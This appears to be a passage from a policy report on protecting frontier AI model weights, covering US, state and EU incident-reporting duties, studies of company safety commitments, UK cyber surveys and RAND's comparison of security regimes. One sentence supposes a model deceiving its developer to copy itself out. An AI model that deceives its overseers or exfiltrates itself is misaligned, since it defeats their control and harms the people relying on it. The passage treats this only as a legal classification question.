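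Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals as they stood in early December 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would displace stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies. An approval requirement would not by itself protect weights from theft before the company applies. On-site evaluators would be more likely to notice weak protection, but giving them access would increase the number of people who could leak something.

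### What a developer must do after a theft

Suppose a large American developer discovers on 15 January 2027 that somebody has copied the weights of its next model. Nobody has been hurt. The company has yearly revenue of $10 billion, sells older models in Europe and has signed the EU code.

| Regime | Does the company have to report the theft? | To whom and how fast | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
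| EU AI Act and its code | Yes under the code, if the Act covers an unreleased model | AI Office, 5 days | $300 million |
| California | Not unless it leads to death or injury | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Not unless it leads to death or injury | Office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Not unless it leads to death or injury | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
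| Cyber Resilience Act | Only if it affects the security of a product on sale | National response team and ENISA, 24 hours | $250 million |

Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach includes the theft of model weights, so the first report is due by 20 January. It covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider need not wait until it has all the information, but has to say what is missing. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days after resolving the incident. It is hard to say when a theft of weights would be resolved, because the company cannot get them back.

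The Act is less clear than the code. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and a theft that has not yet led to any of these may not qualify. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting among the questions the code leaves open. The developer could also argue that the stolen model was still in development and therefore exempt. The Commission could reply that the duty to protect a model covers its whole life, and that the code lists measures specifically for unreleased weights. No court has yet decided between these readings. A signatory that did not report such a theft would take a considerable risk for little benefit.

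In the EU, a company that reported everything on time can still be fined after the theft if its protection was inadequate, because that breaches Article 55. The theft does not prove that the protection was inadequate, since even good defences can fail against an intelligence service, but it would give the AI Office a reason to check.

All three states define a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer has nothing to report on 15 January. If criminals use the model six months later in an attack on a hospital and a patient dies, the deadlines start once the developer learns enough about it. By then a report is too late to help anyone prepare. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger doesn't require an earlier report, because it too applies only to events that already meet the definition.

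A few facts could change this. If the model deceived its developer to copy itself out, the incident might count under another part of the definition, which covers models that use deception to get around controls. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it might not cover a model kept entirely in a Californian data centre. A model stolen halfway through training might not yet have used 10²⁶ operations, and it is unclear whether it would count as a frontier model.

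The state could fine the company without a reportable incident, but the attorney general would have to show that the company broke its framework or made a misleading statement about it. A $1 million fine would be 0.01% of this company's annual revenue.

Other laws may require disclosure for reasons unrelated to AI. If the company's shares trade on a US stock exchange, it must publish a notice within four business days of deciding that the theft is material to investors, unless the US attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. If the thief also took personal data, European privacy law normally gives the company 72 hours to tell a regulator. A private company that lost only the weights quite possibly would not have to tell any American authority.

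### Objections to the new duties

Lawyers and researchers criticise "adequate" and "appropriate" as too vague to follow. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55 and hoped that standards and methods of measurement would fill the gaps. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that sentence does not mention cybersecurity. Defenders of general wording can point to European privacy law, which has long required "appropriate" security and under which regulators have fined companies for plain negligence. An exact list in a statute would also become outdated. These arguments work for obvious failures, such as unencrypted weights on a laptop, but general wording does not help a company that wants to know whether it has to pay to move from SL3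 to SL4.

The missing standards make the vagueness worse. The European standard meant to spell out Article 15 was not due until January 2027, and EN 304 223, which already exists, gives no presumption of compliance. Postponing the high-risk rules gives companies time to read the standard before they have to obey the law, but it also means that nobody can enforce Article 15 before December 2027, even against a provider that ignores poisoning altogether. The Commission did not wait in the same way for the largest models, where the code partly serves as a standard.

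A third complaint is that the laws overlap. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" and notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws regulating AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) emphasises that all three states use the same core template. The texts support the second view, since whole paragraphs are identical. One document can also serve both continents, as METR's *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025) shows. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, combines requirements from the EU code and SB 53 in a single framework. All three states also allow developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal rule instead, if one appears. Developers still face different deadlines and reporting addresses, but a company with $500 million in revenue can manage these. A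 disadvantage of the uniformity, which critics of the patchwork seldom mention, is that Illinois and New York copied California's narrow definition of a reportable theft.

The burden on small firms depends on the law. In the three states, smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but California's and New York's fines for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. Article 15 of the AI Act has no size threshold, so a start-up with ten employees that sells credit-scoring software will need the same kinds of defences as a large bank's supplier. The Act caps a small firm's fine at the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €2 million risks €60,000 rather than €15 million. The cap does not reduce the cost of testing, which may be the larger expense for an honest firm. Exempting small providers would be hard to defend, because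 a poisoned model does a loan applicant the same harm whoever made it.

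## How far voluntary guidance was followed, and what enforcement would take

Most of the legal duties are too new to have a record of compliance, but companies have been able to follow the voluntary guidance since 2023. Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's defences, so researchers have mostly measured what companies publish about them.

### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) covers the 16 companies that had made the commitments by July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged each company by its leading model at the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if the researchers found public evidence that it had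 met the indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that followed in September averaged 45%.

The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, which had three indicators: secure storage, insider detection and restricted access. The average score is 17% in the study's abstract but 23% in its results table. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a data analysis company, which has all three points in the table although, according to the text, no company got full marks. Without Palantir's points, the average is 17% and 11 of the 16 companies score zero. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI met two indicators each, and Amazon and Google met one.

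A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, though the weights may still have been protected. Some of these companies also had little to protect. The researchers acknowledge that the promise made little sense for companies that hardly develop models, and Meta let anyone download its leading model. A point is weak evidence too, because a company could earn it by describing a secure environment, even one that would stop an amateur but not an intelligence service. The study does show that the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept this promise. The need for secrecy explains only part of the lack of disclosure, since at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators.

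### Later studies of developers

By 2025, 20 companies had signed the Seoul commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, but eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could have promised much more than they did.

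Scores for security measures ranged from 0% to 74%. Amazon came first with nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses. Naver, a South Korean internet company, described no measures, and xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to describe a substantial outside check on whether their security was sufficient, and each scored 25% for it. These scores measure written commitments, so a company with strong defences and a short document could score badly, and Amazon's detail does not prove that its controls work.

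METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers commit to securing weights more strongly as models gain dangerous abilities. But Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI could relax this commitment, because both companies' frameworks let them take competitors' practices into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection.

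In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting alternative. The index supports that conclusion for safety but barely covers security. None of its six subject areas is information security, and one of the few related indicators is whether a company pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities, so even a developer with an A could have its model weights stolen.

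Outside estimates of companies' actual security differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which should be enough to stop crime syndicates. Rosen and Covino thought most of them were still vulnerable to highly capable criminals. The essay also lists recent lapses at Anthropic. In April 2026, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. A month earlier, the company had accidentally exposed information about the model and, separately, the source code of its programming tool. Such incidents are better evidence of a company's practice than its framework is, but they are a poor basis for comparing companies, because a company that doesn't notice or disclose its lapses will look safer.

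### AI security in ordinary businesses

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 31% of UK businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of that group, or about 7% of all businesses, had any cybersecurity practice for the risks of AI. The share among businesses already using AI may be higher, since those only considering it may not need a practice yet. But any practice counted, so a business could answer yes because it told staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot.

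The interviews took place between August and December 2025, at least six months after Britain published its AI code. The survey does not show how many businesses followed the code, but few seem to look for advice from the NCSC, which helped write it. When asked where they had sought information on cybersecurity, only 1% named the NCSC without prompting, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. Government guidance therefore probably reaches most small companies through their suppliers, if at all.

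The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a voluntary certificate, in 2014. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, access control and protection against malware. By late 2025, 5% of businesses held the certificate, up from 3% a year earlier. The share rose from 21% to 35% among large businesses and from 5% to 12% among small ones. Only 17% of all businesses had heard of the scheme.

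Twenty-four percent of businesses said they had all five controls, about five times as many as held the certificate. Some of them would probably fail an inspection, and others may be secure but see no reason to pay for a certificate. Most have little financial reason to do more, because the median business that suffered a breach put the cost of its most disruptive one at £0. Pressure from customers may explain why larger companies are ahead. The government requires the certificate for some of its contracts, and 48% of large businesses review the risks from their direct suppliers, compared with 15% of all businesses.

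These figures measure uptake, not whether the certificate prevents attacks. Testing that would require comparing similar companies with and without it. Large businesses are more likely to be certified, but 69% of them reported a breach or attack, compared with 42% of businesses in the smallest group, probably because they are bigger targets and notice more attacks. Comparing all certified businesses with all uncertified ones would therefore make the certificate look harmful. If certificates for AI security spread the same way, they may become common among large suppliers within a decade and remain rare elsewhere.

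### Security rules in other industries

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) look at how the United States gets private companies to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They count seven sets of rules but also discuss an eighth, for cloud services.

| What the rules protect | Who runs them | Main pressure to comply | Problem the study describes |
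|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | CISA | Legal duty | Cybersecurity guidance unchanged for over ten years; legal authority expired in 2023 |
| Electric grid | Industry body and federal regulator | Fines | Standards did not cover all leading practice |
| Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Loss of licence | None comparable |
| Classified information held by contractors | Defense Department agency | Loss of clearance | Too burdensome for some small firms |
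| Other sensitive defence information | Defense Department | Loss of contracts | Contractors wrongly reported that they complied |
| Health records | Health Department | Fines, publicity | Too few investigators |
| Payment cards | Industry council | Pressure from the industry | Some scanning tools missed known flaws |
| Cloud services for federal agencies | General Services Administration | Loss of authorisation | Delays led agencies to use unapproved services |

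From these cases, Mitch and colleagues identify four things these rules need: an institution with legal authority, experts and staff; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, more companies failed to adopt the required protection. The researchers could not determine which set of rules prevented the most attacks, because too little relevant data is public.

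The requirements can prescribe a measure or only a result. A rule that every chemical store needs a fence is easy to check but makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus. A rule that the store must keep intruders out suits the laboratory too, but the company has to write a plan and an inspector has to judge it. Small companies often lack the staff to write such plans. The payment card rules combine the two by prescribing measures but letting a company substitute another measure if it can show that the substitute achieves the same objective.

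Verification and enforcement depend on each other. Recall the invented company that would pay 10 million a year for a security control but save only 4 million in expected losses. A fine changes its decision if

q · F > 10 million − 4 million,

where q is the yearly chance that someone discovers the missing control and fines the company, and F is the fine. A single fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, would be too small even if discovery were certain. A fine of $10 million would work if the chance of discovery were above 60%. The EU's maximum of $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue would work at any chance above 2%. If nobody checks, q is zero and no fine is large enough. Real companies also worry about their reputation, and regulators seldom impose the maximum, but the example shows why a high fine on paper may achieve little.

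### The electric grid and health records

The electric grid is the study's best example of voluntary rules becoming enforceable. In 1965, a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry body that emerged from the investigation, now called NERC, wrote voluntary reliability standards. Some power companies did not fully follow them, even though companies depend on one another when demand is high and one careless company can endanger the rest. NERC itself asked Congress for the authority to enforce the standards, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still writes the standards, and a federal regulator approves and can enforce them.

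After 40 years and repeated blackouts, power companies could no longer ignore the rules. That did not ensure the rules were good enough, and a government review in 2019 found that the cybersecurity standards still left out some leading practice. A stolen AI model might not give governments the same kind of warning as a blackout, because the theft itself causes no visible damage.

A binding rule can be widely broken if hardly anyone checks compliance, as happened with the security of US health records. A 1996 law, HIPAA, led to security rules that now cover more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. In the early years, the US health department mostly relied on them to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The number of investigators fell by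 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches increased sharply. At one point there were 60 investigators, or one for about every 17,000 organisations.

Defence contractors could once declare for themselves that they met the Pentagon's security rules. Audits of a sample in 2019 found that some had no multifactor authentication, and these findings led to the outside assessments that many contractors now need.

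Frontier AI should be easier to oversee in one respect, because a regulator would deal with perhaps a dozen developers instead of a million clinics. The harder problem is finding inspectors who understand both AI systems and the methods of foreign intelligence services and would work for a government salary.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to apply these lessons to AI developers.

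| Option | Who takes part | Consequence of failing | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | All developers of high-risk models | Fines, suspension of training or release | High | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that join | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
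| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to | None | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to protect those models against attacks by states. Government hackers would test the defences. Developers would also have to report serious security incidents, such as data theft, within 72 hours. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million, with a cap such as 2% of revenue. A computing-power threshold is simple but crude, because a developer can distil a capable model with much less computing power.

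Requiring approval for federal use would need no new law, since the government can change its own purchasing rules, but developers could opt out. The required security would depend on the data the model handles. A model used with personnel data would need up to SL3, and one used with secret intelligence would need SL5. RAND had concluded in an earlier study that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so the government would have to wait, accept weaker security or help developers reach SL5.

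An industry body would know best which measures work, but it would have to set rules its members accept and be willing to expel a member. The fourth option would leave the decision to companies and help them, for example with intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and tests by government hackers.

The researchers leave the choice among these options open. They think strict law may be justified if frontier models could cause a catastrophe, and lighter arrangements if the danger is smaller. The ratings in the table are their own judgements, based on the case studies and 17 interviews, few of which were with people working at AI companies at the time.

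### The case for voluntary guidance, and the record

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to the agencies' advice to dilute poisoned data, which experiments undermined five months later. Nobody had to follow the advice, and the agencies can withdraw it at any time. If a statute had required the method, developers would have had to keep paying for it until the legislature changed the law, and the chemical plant guidance shows how long outdated rules can last.

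Voluntary guidance is also easier to agree on. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the 2023 Guidelines within a year of ChatGPT's release, whereas a text with penalties would have needed approval from 18 legislatures. Companies may more sincerely follow rules they helped to write than rules from outside, which they may treat as a box-ticking exercise. Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing voluntary channels between developers and government because this would be faster than creating new institutions. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

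The evidence for the speed of voluntary guidance is stronger than the evidence for companies' sincerity. The agencies published several detailed texts between April 2024 and May 2026, while the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems by 16 months. Even so, the advice on AI agents lagged well behind the threat. Eleven companies published nothing that earned a point for weight security, although all of them had agreed to the promise.

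Critics of voluntary guidance argue that competition discourages spending on security. The clauses about competitors in the frameworks and the weakened promises to pause fit this explanation. But companies do not publish their security budgets, so nobody can show how much they would spend with less competition. The largest developers also have their own reasons to protect expensive models, and some have invested a lot in security. The evidence is stronger for the critics' other two complaints, that uptake is uneven and that hardly anyone checks whether companies follow the guidance.

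Binding rules have a short track record in AI. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published fuller frameworks or updated existing ones as American and European deadlines approached. This suggests that legal deadlines improve what companies publish, though it is not yet evidence that their defences improve as well.

Law can also work with flexible guidance by setting a duty and leaving experts to write the details, as on the electric grid and in the EU's harmonised standards. This addresses the worry that law will lock in weak practice, provided that someone keeps the standards current, but it doesn't settle how strong the protection should be. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business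 decision. If they are right, the required protection should be stronger than what a company would choose to protect its own profits.

### Checking defences without publishing them

Publishing the details of a defence can help attackers as well as auditors, for example by showing a thief how much data an account can copy before an alarm sounds. A confidential audit is meant to keep such details from attackers. The company shows an independent assessor its full security plan, including the parts it would black out in public. The assessor compares the plan with the rules, interviews staff, checks the settings of real systems and may hire people to try to break in. The company and the regulator receive the detailed findings, and the public gets a short conclusion. Illinois will require a roughly similar audit every year from 2028.

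Publishing a weakness before it is fixed invites attacks. Under the first of RAND's options, a company would have 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days to fix moderate ones. The regulator would publish common weaknesses without naming the companies, but could name a company that failed to comply.

An assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to make audits lenient, so the regulator or an industry body would need to accredit assessors and check their work. Independent tests of the tools used in payment card security audits found that some missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Information can also leak through assessors, as Anthropic's trouble with a contractor's access suggests. However, assessors rarely need a copy of the weights, because they can check who is able to copy them by looking at access settings and logs on the company's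 premises.

The public conclusion also has to be informative. The public learns little from "the company followed its plan" if the plan was weak. It would learn much more from "the company meets SL3", but publishing that a developer had only reached SL2 would show criminals which one to attack. A regulator could keep the level confidential and still announce that a company had broken the rules and paid a fine. The US nuclear regulator posts violations and penalties on its website, although nuclear plants also have security details to hide.
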